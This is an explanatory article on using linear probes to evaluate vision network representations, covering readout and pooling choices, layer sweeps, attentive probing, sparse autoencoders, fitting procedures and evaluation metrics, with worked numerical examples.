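# Evaluating the representations of vision networks with linear probes

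## What a linear probe is and what its score means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal signals of a neural network to find out what information can easily be read from them. The network stays fixed during this training. Language researchers were fitting classifiers to word vectors by 2015, according to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for image networks. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places at once without changing what they measure.

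Suppose a small network has learned to compress drawings of geometric shapes. It reduces each 64 by 64 pixel image from 4,096 values to 256 numbers, then rebuilds the drawing from those 256 as accurately as it can. It is trained without labels. After training, a researcher freezes the weights, runs several thousand new drawings through the network, and saves the 256 numbers for each one, along with a label for whether the drawing contains a triangle. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, called the probe, to most of the saved data and tests it on the rest. If the probe is right for 95 drawings in 100, the 256 numbers evidently contain information about triangles that a linear classifier can use. It is much less clear what else the 95% shows, and most of the debate over probes has been about that.

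Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, ran experiments similar to this one. They trained two small networks to rebuild such drawings, froze them, and added a third network trained on ordinary photographs. They then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder (another kind of network, described below) and trained classifiers to detect which of eight shapes an image contained. Their reported scores on these images come from boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear probes, but the logic of the experiment is the same.

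### Activations in three kinds of network

A neural network transforms its input in steps called layers. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one image, or for one part of it. The base model is the frozen network under study. The form of its activations depends on its architecture, and three architectures recur in this work.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every number in one layer to every number in the next. Each layer's output for an image is a single list of numbers. The MLP that Erdogan and Lucic trained turns 4,096 pixels into 256 numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular place in the image.

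A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its activation is a grid with a list of numbers at each position, one per filter, or "channel". In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the grid has 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels partway through and 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels at the end. The small convolutional network in the shape experiments ends with filters that cover the entire grid, which again leaves a single list of 256 numbers.

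A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Attention updates each token using information from the others. Most versions add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information about the whole image. For a 224-by-224 image cut into 16-pixel patches, each layer of these versions produces 197 tokens, 196 for the patches plus the class token.

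Fitting a probe to a grid or to 197 tokens first requires choosing a layer, the positions to use from it, and a way to combine them. This choice, called the readout, produces the single vector that the probe receives.

### The classifier and its loss

Write h for that vector and suppose there are D possible answers. The probe that Alain and Bengio define is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per answer, and b holds one offset per answer. Multiplying a row of W by h, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for that answer. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts W and b, and nothing else, to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled examples:

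L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Here pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct answer for example i. With natural logarithms, the loss on an example is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when a confident mistake leaves it at 0.1.

For a yes-or-no question, only the difference between the two rows of W matters, so the triangle probe comes down to 256 weights and one threshold. It draws a flat boundary through the space of activations and answers "yes" on one side. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, which means there are no poor local minima, so the result depends on the activations and the labels and hardly at all on the probe's initial weights. They also block the probe's training signal from reaching the base model. Otherwise the network would start to learn about triangles, and the probe's score would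 no longer show what the network had learned without it.

### Why a better score does not mean more information

Even if a probe scores 75% on an early layer and 100% on a later one, the later layer can't contain more information about triangles. Alain and Bengio explain why using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory.

Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures in bits how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. If X determines Y, perhaps with some noise, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

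I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Let X be an image, T the answer to "is there a triangle?", and H₁ and H₂ the complete outputs of two successive layers. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, and processing can lose information about the image but never add any, so the mutual information satisfies I(T;H₂) ≤ I(T;H₁) ≤ I(T;X). Any information about triangles in the second layer's output was therefore already in the first layer's output and in the pixels. Because T is a yes-or-no answer, this information is at most one bit.

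A layer can rearrange the information it receives so that a linear probe scores higher. For example, suppose an activation is a single number x, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" when x is more than 1 away from zero. The "yes" cases lie at both ends, but a linear probe on x can place only one threshold, so it is right at most 75% of the time. If the next layer computes u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), a linear probe that answers "yes" when u + v exceeds 1 is always right. The score rises by 25 points even though both layers hold exactly the same information, since x = u − v.

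Alain and Bengio compare a hexadecimal dump of an image file with a picture of a lion. The dump contains more information, but only the picture helps a person who needs to run from the lion. They describe networks as producing representations that are convenient for computation, which is how they reconcile the data processing inequality with their finding that deeper layers of image classifiers gave better probes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this idea. Its example is intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. When the definition of information accounts for limits on the reader's computing power, processing can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds for it.

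The inequality applies to a layer's complete output, and a single token is only part of that output. Attention can copy information into a token from the others. When probes on the class token improve with depth, some of the gain may come from information arriving from the patches, in addition to any rearrangement of what the class token already held. The same caution applies to a branch that a skip connection bypasses, because later layers also receive information through the skip connection.

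### Present, accessible, used

People often use one probe score to claim that information is present in the activation, that it is linearly accessible, and that the network uses it. Information can easily be present without being linearly accessible, or linearly accessible without being used by the network.

The weakest claim a probe's score can support is that the information is present. If a probe does better on new images than any guess made without the activation, the activation carries some information about the answer. This is expected for drawings of shapes, since the pixels carry that information too. A poor score, however, does not show that the information is absent. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examined vision networks that had been trained further as parts of systems that also handle text. In two of these systems, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl,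 linear probes on the vision network alone were worse after this training at recovering which object an image showed and the object's typical colour. Linear probes could recover both again in the language part of the system. The paper treats the drop as a change in accessibility, and notes that a nonlinear probe might have recovered more from the vision network. A linear probe is probably the wrong tool for measuring how much information is present, given the argument, reported by Belinkov, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate.

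A probe's score directly measures linear accessibility, and only for the particular question the probe is trained to answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were instead "my stone" and "your stone", relative to the player about to move, probes on a middle layer reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but a linear classifier cannot combine those two facts. A researcher who had tried only the colour labels might well have reported that the network did not represent the board linearly.

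The score also depends on the images. If triangles in the training drawings happen to cover fewer pixels than the other shapes, a probe can do well by measuring the amount of ink, and test drawings from the same generator would not reveal this. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, calls success on new examples from the training distribution "weak decodability". "Strong decodability" requires the probe to keep working, without retraining, after a deliberate change to the features of the input on which the answer depends. Most reported probe scores measure weak decodability.

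Even when a probe decodes information accurately, the network may not use it. The best example in vision is probably *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, in which Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles without mistakes. They then fitted linear probes for the count at every layer, and separately swapped activations between images to see whether the network's answer changed. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object tokens, but swapping them could change the answer from one to two. Probes could decode the count from the class token by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the last layers.

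The evidence comes from a single trained network. The probes had 750 training images for tokens 768 numbers long, so a shortage of examples could explain some of the weakness in the middle layers. It would not affect the finding about the final layers, where the count was easy to read but the network did not use it. Networks also encode information that their task does not require. In earlier experiments with text, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on synthetic tasks and found that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was noise with respect to the task.

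*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, argues that a probe can establish that a property is encoded, can compare layers, and is a good source of hypotheses. It rules out concluding from a high score that the network uses a property, or from a low score that the property is missing.

### Ranking networks and interpreting one network

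How much this matters depends on the purpose of the probe. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) mentions two established uses. One is recovering a chosen property from a frozen network. The other, called linear evaluation, is judging pretrained image networks by how well a linear classifier performs on their activations.

Linear evaluation compares networks using the same images, labels and fitting procedure. The aim is to find the network whose activations will work best for some later task. It doesn't matter whether a network used the information for its original task, because the later task only needs that information to be accessible. The comparison can mislead when other conditions differ. One network may give the probe 256 numbers and another 768, and Belinkov warns that networks usually differ in their training data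 too, so a gap in scores tells us little about architecture.

To interpret a single network, researchers hold it fixed and vary the layer or the property they probe for. The probe itself then complicates the result because, as Chandrasekhar and Melnyk put it, the score reflects both the representation and the observer fitted to it. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which is impossible to tell without something to compare it with. A relative claim such as "triangles are easier to read at layer 8 than at layer 4" is safer than an absolute one such as "this network has a concept of a triangle".

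### Sparse autoencoders and the linear representation hypothesis

Probing also requires someone to think of the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the base model's activations from a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will match one concept.

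The hope rests on two ideas. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_C d_C

If that is right for triangles, it also explains why a linear probe can find them. The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that C, the number of concepts, is far larger than the number of entries in h. In that case, the network cannot give each concept its own entry, or even make all the concepts' directions perpendicular. It uses nearly perpendicular directions instead, which works because few concepts occur in any one image.

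A network that represents three shapes in two dimensions can confuse them. Let "triangle" be the direction (1, 0), "square" (0.6, 0.8) and "circle" (0.6, −0.8). An image with only one of these shapes gives an activation that identifies it. An image with a square and a circle gives the sum of their directions, (1.2, 0), which is the same activation as a strong triangle. The first entry alone doesn't identify a shape either, because it is positive for all three.

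An SAE tries to undo this mixing. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the version for vision networks as an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a typical activation b_pre, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function σ. The result z holds the latents, usually many more of them than there are entries in h. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own column of W_dec and adds up the columns to give ĥ, the reconstruction. Those columns play the part of the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The original training loss has two terms:

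L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sum of the latents' sizes times a constant λ, pushes most latents to zero, but it also makes the remaining latents smaller than they should be. TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty. The encoder computes all its values, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the values (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4) become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4). Erdogan and Lucic use TopK, with K set to 4 or 8 for the shape images.

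It is unclear whether SAE latents are as good as their reputation. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all of a network's concepts are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have undermined the strong form. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the final layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, appears to organise handwritten digits by their closeness to central points. The weak form still stands, but it is hard to refute and doesn't guarantee that any particular concept is a direction. SAEs are also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that an SAE retrained from a different random start often keeps fewer than half of its latents.

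A sparse and accurate decomposition may also be hard for people to understand. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this on three image networks. They had a language model guess each latent's meaning from captions of image patches, and scored the guess by how well it predicted where else the latent was active. The usual measures of SAE quality correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Erdogan and Lucic address this problem by going back to labels. They reason that if an SAE has captured real structure in the images, a classifier that sees only the SAE's output should be able to answer questions whose answers are already known.

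## Choosing the layer and the pooling

The readout produces the vector h that the probe receives. For some networks, changing the readout moves the score by more than ten points, so two studies that use different readouts can easily disagree about the same network and property.

With an MLP, the researcher has little to choose except the layer, because the output is already a vector. With the grid of a convolutional network or the tokens of a transformer, the researcher also has to reduce or flatten the output into a vector h, and the method determines the size of the probe. If h has n entries and there are D possible answers, the probe has D(n + 1) parameters, counting weights and biases, or n + 1 for a yes-or-no question.

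| Readout | Example | Entries in h | Parameters, yes-or-no | Parameters, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | MLP layer of 256 units | 256 | 257 | 257,000 |
| Flattening | ResNet-50 grid, 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 401,409 | 401,409,000 |
| Average pooling | the same grid | 512 | 513 | 513,000 |
| Fixed random subset | 5,000 entries of the same grid | 5,000 | 5,001 | 5,001,000 |
| Class token | transformer with tokens of 768 numbers | 768 | 769 | 769,000 |
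| Class token joined to averaged patches | the same transformer | 1,536 | 1,537 | 1,537,000 |

Flattening lays every entry of the grid end to end, so it keeps all the information, including where in the image each filter responded. But the 1,000-class probe in the table has about 15 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 itself, and even the yes-or-no probe has more weights than most shape datasets have drawings. When h has more entries than there are training images, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's measurements are meaningless in that situation.

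Average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over all positions, which removes information about where a filter responded unless the channels themselves encode position. This loss hardly matters for detecting whether an image contains a triangle, but it could ruin a probe for whether the triangle is to the left of the square. Averaging can also dilute the signal from small objects. If a triangle covers 4 of 196 patches, its tokens get about 2% of the weight in the average, although attention may already have copied some of their content into other tokens. Max pooling, which keeps each channel's largest value, is an alternative for small objects.

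Alain and Bengio suggested three remedies for very large layers. The first is a fixed random subset, which keeps the same randomly chosen entries for every image. They used it on Inception v3, a convolutional network whose first layers output a few million numbers per image, so that a single probe could take up gigabytes. The second is to learn a projection to a smaller space, but they thought this "probably a worse idea than it sounds", since the projection matrix can take more storage than the probe. The third, which they used on ResNet-50, is to pool each channel over height and width, which leaves one number per channel.

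The class token needs no pooling. Concatenating it with the averaged patch tokens doubles the size of the probe, often for a small gain. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues, 2026) compares both readouts for DINOv2 on ImageNet. The class token alone gave 80.1% and the concatenated vector 80.4%, each with the best of five learning rates. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports 83.2% for an ordinary linear probe on the same network and dataset. The difference in procedure between the two papers evidently affected the score about ten times as much as adding the 768 averaged patch features did.

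### The rise with depth in ResNet-50

In a classic study, Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks to predict the ImageNet categories that the network had learned to recognise. Validation error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. Error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 at the eighth block.

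Some of this improvement could come from the size of the probes, because pooling leaves one number per channel and deeper layers have more channels. If Alain and Bengio pooled the input in the same way, the first probe had three inputs, roughly the picture's average colour. The last probe had 2,048. With 1,000 classes, the first probe would have 4,000 parameters and the last about two million.

Blocks with equal numbers of channels give a fairer comparison. The eighth to thirteenth blocks all have 1,024 channels, and the error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across them. Across the last three blocks, which have 2,048 channels each, it fell from 0.41 to 0.31. The error rose only at the eighth block, where the number of channels doubled. Probe size therefore probably explains little of the fall in error after the first few blocks.

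### Does accuracy still rise with depth?

Many studies still probe only the last layer. In recent networks this is often a poor choice, though how poor depends on how much the probing task differs from the pretraining task.

Doubts about using the final layer grew out of work on language models. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that in nearly every text task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. For most of the vision transformers in the same study, the final layer was best. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that those vision experiments used only ImageNet, which was part of the networks' pretraining data.

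A wider test probed the class token at every layer of one vision transformer with 86 million parameters, using 11 image datasets. The further a dataset was from the pretraining photographs, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. After the network was trained further on each dataset, probes on the last layers did best. This fits the ResNet-50 result, where the probes' labels were the network's own training labels.

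Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found the same pattern when the test images differed systematically from the training images. One of their datasets, CMNIST, consists of coloured handwritten digits, and the relationship between colour and label changes between training and testing. With plenty of labelled examples from the changed distribution, probes on the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat probes on the layer before the output by 16.8 points on CMNIST and by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruptions. For vision transformers, the gain was only about one point on these two datasets, and on a third the intermediate layers did slightly worse.

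One explanation is that a classifier's last layers gather all images of a class close to a single point, and so discard differences between them that another task may need. How the network was trained also matters. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis from 2022, examined which images are near one another at each layer. In a 152-layer ResNet, groups matching the ImageNet categories appeared only close to the output. In a vision transformer, they began to form in the middle layers. In iGPT, which learned to generate images without labels, images of the same class were neighbours mainly in the middle layers.

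The largest sweep so far, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), also compared places within each layer. It fitted nearly 90,000 probes to 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets, averaging the patch tokens at eight places in each block. Each block contains a small feedforward network that widens every token, usually fourfold, applies a nonlinear function, and narrows the token again. The widened token, taken just after the nonlinear function, gave the best results in 64.8% of the 270 network-dataset pairs. The block's final output, the usual choice, was best in 5.9%.

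Making h four times longer also gives the probe about four times as many parameters, which may explain part of the advantage but can't explain all of it. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, the earlier experiments with the 86-million-parameter network also tested the widened token just before the nonlinear function, where it is as long as it is just after. The best accuracy over all layers was 59.9% just before the function, 63.4% just after it and 59.8% at the block's output.

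The best depth differed between the two sets of experiments. With the class token of the single network, the widened output did best in the middle layers and much worse near the end when the images were unfamiliar. With averaged patches and 15 networks, the last layer was most often the best. Both the networks and the readouts differed, so it is hard to say which caused the difference in results, but the best layer for one kind of pooling may not be the best for another.

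### Attentive probing

Average pooling gives every patch the same weight, while an attentive probe learns which patches to favour. In the simplest version the researcher adds one trainable vector q, the query, with as many entries as a token. For patch tokens x₁ to x_P, the probe computes

aᵢ = exp(xᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · q)

h = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ

The product xᵢ · q is a score for patch i, and a softmax over the patches turns the scores into weights. If three patches score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If q is all zeros, every patch gets the same weight, which is plain average pooling. The weighted average h then goes to the linear classifier as before. Training adjusts q, W and b together and leaves the base model unchanged.

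Larger versions use M queries, which can settle on different parts of an object. Query j has its own weights aᵢⱼ and its own trainable matrix Vⱼ, and produces a shorter vector:

hⱼ = Vⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ

The M short vectors are joined end to end into a vector h with r entries. For tokens of n numbers and D classes, the probe has Mn + rn + D(r + 1) parameters. With 32 queries, n = r = 768, and 1,000 classes, the total is 24,576 + 589,824 + 769,000, or about 1.38 million.

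*Attention, Please!* calls this design "efficient probing" and compares it with earlier ones. The main test network was a masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer that learned by rebuilding photographs with most of their patches missing. On ImageNet, a linear probe reached 66.7% with averaged patches and 67.7% with the class token. One query raised this to 71.7% and added fewer than 800 parameters. A 12-head attentive probe from AIM, an earlier project, reached 75.1% with 1.95 million parameters, and efficient probing with 12 queries matched it with 1.36 million. With 32 queries it reached 75.6%. The probe designed for V-JEPA, a video network, adds a small MLP after the attention and reached 74.1%, so the MLP did not help here.

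The gain varies enormously between networks, and this can change their ranking:

| Network | Main training task | Linear probe | Efficient probing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | removing noise from images | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |
| SimMIM ViT-B | rebuilding hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% | 13.6 |
| MAE ViT-B | rebuilding hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | giving matching summaries of two views of an image | 74.3% | 75.1% | 0.8 |
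| DINO ViT-B | giving matching summaries of two views of an image | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |

Masked image modelling, the method behind MAE and SimMIM, trains a network to fill in hidden patches. This task doesn't require one token to summarise the whole image, so useful information stays spread across the patches. BYOL and DINO learn by producing a summary of the image, which a linear probe can read directly. MAE trails BYOL by 6.6 points under linear probing but leads by half a point under efficient probing. The linear probe ranking therefore partly reflects where the information sits in each network.

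Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, reached a similar conclusion with a different probe that learns an order in which to read the patches. On photographs of birds and cars, the class token worked better for DINOv2, while the learned order helped with MAE.

A fair objection to attention is that it makes the probe stronger. The weights depend on the activation, so h is no longer a linear function of it, and a higher score may reflect what the probe learned to compute. *Self-labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) favours a weak probe because a linear classifier can discriminate little by itself, so its success depends heavily on the representation. The concern is greater for video networks of the V-JEPA type. *Attention, Please!* attributes the gain from attention to scattered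 information, but *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) repeats another explanation from V-JEPA's developers, that nothing in such a network's training favours linearly separable features. A probe with attention and an MLP may then perform computation that the network did not.

*Attention, Please!* responds with a smaller attentive probe. With 48 queries and an h of 96 entries, it has just over 200,000 parameters, close to a quarter of the linear probe's 769,000, and still reaches 70.3% on MAE. This answers the complaint about size but not the one about nonlinearity, because a probe with few parameters can still compute something that no linear probe can.

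The uneven gains are probably better evidence. After full training on the ImageNet labels, MAE and DINO reach similar accuracies, 83.6% and 82.8%, so DINO had room to improve on its linear score of 77.3%. Attention added only half a point, and a probe that produced the answer by itself should have added more.

Whether the objection matters depends on what the probe is used for. An attentive probe is a reasonable test for choosing a network for later work, provided that the later system can also use attention. A claim that a property is linearly accessible needs the linear score as well, because the attentive score supports only the weaker claim that the property is accessible to a readout that can select patches.

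Shape images allow a further check, because the researcher knows which patches each shape covers. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares a summary token, average pooling and a one-query attentive probe with an average over only the patches that overlap the target. The last serves as an upper bound because it uses the target's known location. When the task is to identify a shape, a high score on the target's patches and a low score on the average over all patches would suggest that the pooling is the problem.

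Selecting patches by a simple rule is riskier. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) fitted linear probes to only the longest token vectors in two image networks with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. In MambaOut, the probes did best with the smallest selection, because the longest vectors tend to lie on the object. In VMamba, the longest vectors often lie on the background, and the number selected made little difference.

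### Sweeping layers and reporting the sweep

Probing every task at the same layer can make a network look worse at some tasks than it is. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues probed the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 at different places in the network. On photographs of flowers, the last layer's output gave 99.6%, and no other place improved on it by more than 0.1 points. On Quickdraw, a collection of rough line sketches and perhaps their closest dataset to drawings of shapes, the last layer gave 59.6% and the best place gave 68.0%. The choice of place also affected comparisons between networks. DINOv3, a newer network of the same size, led DINOv2 on Quickdraw by 1.4 points at the last layer, but the two tied when each was probed at its best place.

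The authors chose these best places by their accuracy on the test images, so the gains are upper bounds, as they acknowledge. They also tried always using the widened feedforward output of the last block, which needs no search. It beat the usual readout in 63.7% of the pairs and recovered about 42% of the possible gain, but it lowered DINOv3's accuracy by 1.8 points on both textures and aircraft. It is a better default than the last layer's output, but it can't replace a sweep.

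The choice of pooling can change the conclusions drawn from a layer sweep. *Attention, Please!* probed several layers of the 12-layer MAE. Efficient probing scored 69.6% at layer 6 and 75.6% at layer 12, with a peak of 75.9% at layer 10, so much of the information about categories was already available in the patch tokens at layer 6 to a probe that could select among them. The linear probe scored 45.8% at layer 6 and 67.7% at layer 12, which on its own would suggest that most of this information becomes accessible in the second half of the network.

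A sound procedure for a sweep is as follows.

1. List the candidate layers, positions and poolings before fitting any probe. When comparing networks of different depths, use the same fractions of depth, so that each network gets the same number of attempts.
2. Divide the labelled images into training, validation and test sets. Fit every candidate on the first, choose between them on the second, and score only the chosen one on the third. Uselis and Oh selected their layers this way.
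3. Decide in advance whether to choose a layer for each probing task or one for the whole battery. A choice for each task shows what the network makes accessible anywhere, while a single layer shows what one vector holds all at once.
4. Report the validation score at every layer, the number of candidates, the chosen readout with its parameter count, and the test score at the last layer for comparison.

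The separate test set matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a sweep covers 12 layers and 3 poolings, all 36 candidates have a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation set has 500 images. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 36 scores would average about 2.1 standard errors above the true accuracy, or nearly 84%. In practice, the candidates are scored on the same validation images, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it grows with every option added. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), a study of CT scans, searched over five poolings and four learning rates, or 20 candidates before any choice of layer.

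The validation images used to choose the layer also have to match the claim being tested. Uselis and Oh drew theirs from the same shifted distribution as the test images, which is common practice in that field and reasonable when a few such images are available. To test whether a probe still works under an unforeseen shift, a researcher has to choose the layer using images from the original distribution, and may well choose a different one.

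## Fitting the probe and checking it against controls

After the readout has turned every image into a vector h, fitting a linear probe to a few thousand drawings takes seconds. Most of the work is checking that the score is meaningful. A leak between training and test images can inflate it, a badly chosen penalty can lower it, and some probes score well on activations that don't depend on the network's training.

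### Splitting the images

Related images have to be all in the training set or all in the test set. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 drawings, adds nine slightly shifted copies of each, and randomly assigns 80% of the 10,000 images to training. The chance that a given test image has no other version of the same drawing in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The probe can then do well by recognising drawings from the training set. The researcher can prevent this by splitting the original 1,000 drawings first and putting each one's copies in the same set.

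Video frames raise the same problem. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to a network that controls a robot arm, to predict the positions of the gripper and the object it handles. Frames from one episode look nearly alike, so the researchers assigned each whole episode to one of five groups, or folds. They fitted the probe on four folds and scored it on the fifth, rotating until every fold had served as the test set. This method, called cross-validation, suits small datasets because every image gets a prediction from a probe that was not fitted on it or on related images.

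When yes-answers are rare, each set should also contain about the same proportion of them, which is called stratifying. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) held out a stratified 20% of their labelled training images for validation and chose all settings using only those images.

### Standardising and fitting

The entries of h can have very different scales. To put them on a common one, the researcher computes the mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ of each entry over the training images and replaces hⱼ with

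(hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

The validation and test features are standardized with the same mⱼ and sⱼ as the training features. In cross-validation, these values are computed separately for each fold, using only its training part. Feature entries that never vary have sⱼ = 0 and should be removed.

Standardising matters because most fits add a penalty on large weights. An entry with tiny values needs a large weight to influence the prediction, so without standardising, the penalty would suppress it merely because of its scale.

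Ridge regression is the simplest fit. Stack the n training vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and let Y hold a target of 1 for the right answer and −1 for the others. Ridge regression minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY, so the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

W has one column per answer, and the prediction is the answer with the highest score. When the columns of X have mean zero, the unpenalised offset b is the average of the targets. If four images each have a single standardised entry, which is −1 for two images with target −1 and 1 for two images with target 1, then XᵀX and XᵀY are both 4. The weight is 4/(4 + λ), which is 1 without a penalty and 0.5 when λ is 4. With 4,000 such images, λ = 4 would hardly change the weight, so a value of λ copied from another study may have a very different effect.

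Yu and Park used this formula with λ = 0.1 and ten training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The formula needs no learning rate and gives the same answer every time. Because XᵀX does not depend on the labels, one matrix factorisation can be reused for every probing task in a battery.

Logistic regression is the softmax probe with cross-entropy loss from the first section, usually with the same penalty added. It gives probabilities, which some of the scores below require. Without the penalty, the fit never converges if a flat boundary separates the training images perfectly, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

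For millions of images, or for probes with trainable attention, researchers normally use gradient descent. They then also have to choose a learning rate, typically by trying values from a range such as 0.0001 to 0.1, each about three times the last. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow. An undertrained probe gives a low score, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the information is inaccessible.

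The researcher chooses λ by fitting the probe at several powers of ten and keeping the value with the best validation score. The best λ can differ between layers and between probing tasks, so using a single value for all of them may favour some over others.

Finally, the experiment should be repeated with different images and, for claims about a kind of network, with separately trained base models, because rerunning ridge regression on the same data only reproduces the same number. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk trained five base models from different random seeds for each task. Repetition helps show whether a difference between networks is meaningful. Erol and colleagues report that, with the standard training loss, a linear probe on CIFAR-10 photographs reached 81.55 ± 0.40% for ResNet-18 and 82.13 ± 0.92% for the larger ResNet-50. Given those intervals, the 0.58-point gap is too small to show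 that the larger network is better.

### Scores for yes-or-no and continuous answers

Accuracy is the share of test images that the probe classifies correctly. It can make a probe look better than it is when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test drawings contain a triangle, and the probe predicts a triangle in 120 drawings, 80 of them correctly. It makes 40 false alarms and misses 20 triangles. Its accuracy is 94%, but a probe that never predicts a triangle would get 90%.

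Precision and recall look only at the yes-answers:

precision = true yeses / all yeses the probe gave = 80/120 = 0.67

recall = true yeses / all images whose answer is yes = 80/100 = 0.80

The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a probe can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. A probe that always answers "no" scores zero, but one that always answers "yes" scores above zero, and its score rises with the base rate.

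Two other scores are common. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on yes-images and on no-images. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen yes-image higher than a randomly chosen no-image. Guessing gives 0.5 on both, whatever the base rate, and AUROC also does not depend on the probe's threshold.

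For a continuous answer, such as the horizontal position of a triangle, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true value for test image i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. There is no lower limit. If the true positions are 10, 20 and 30 pixels and the predictions are 12, 20 and 28, R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. If the predictions are 50, 60 and 70, R² is 1 − 4,800/200 = −23, even though the predictions rise exactly in step with the truth.

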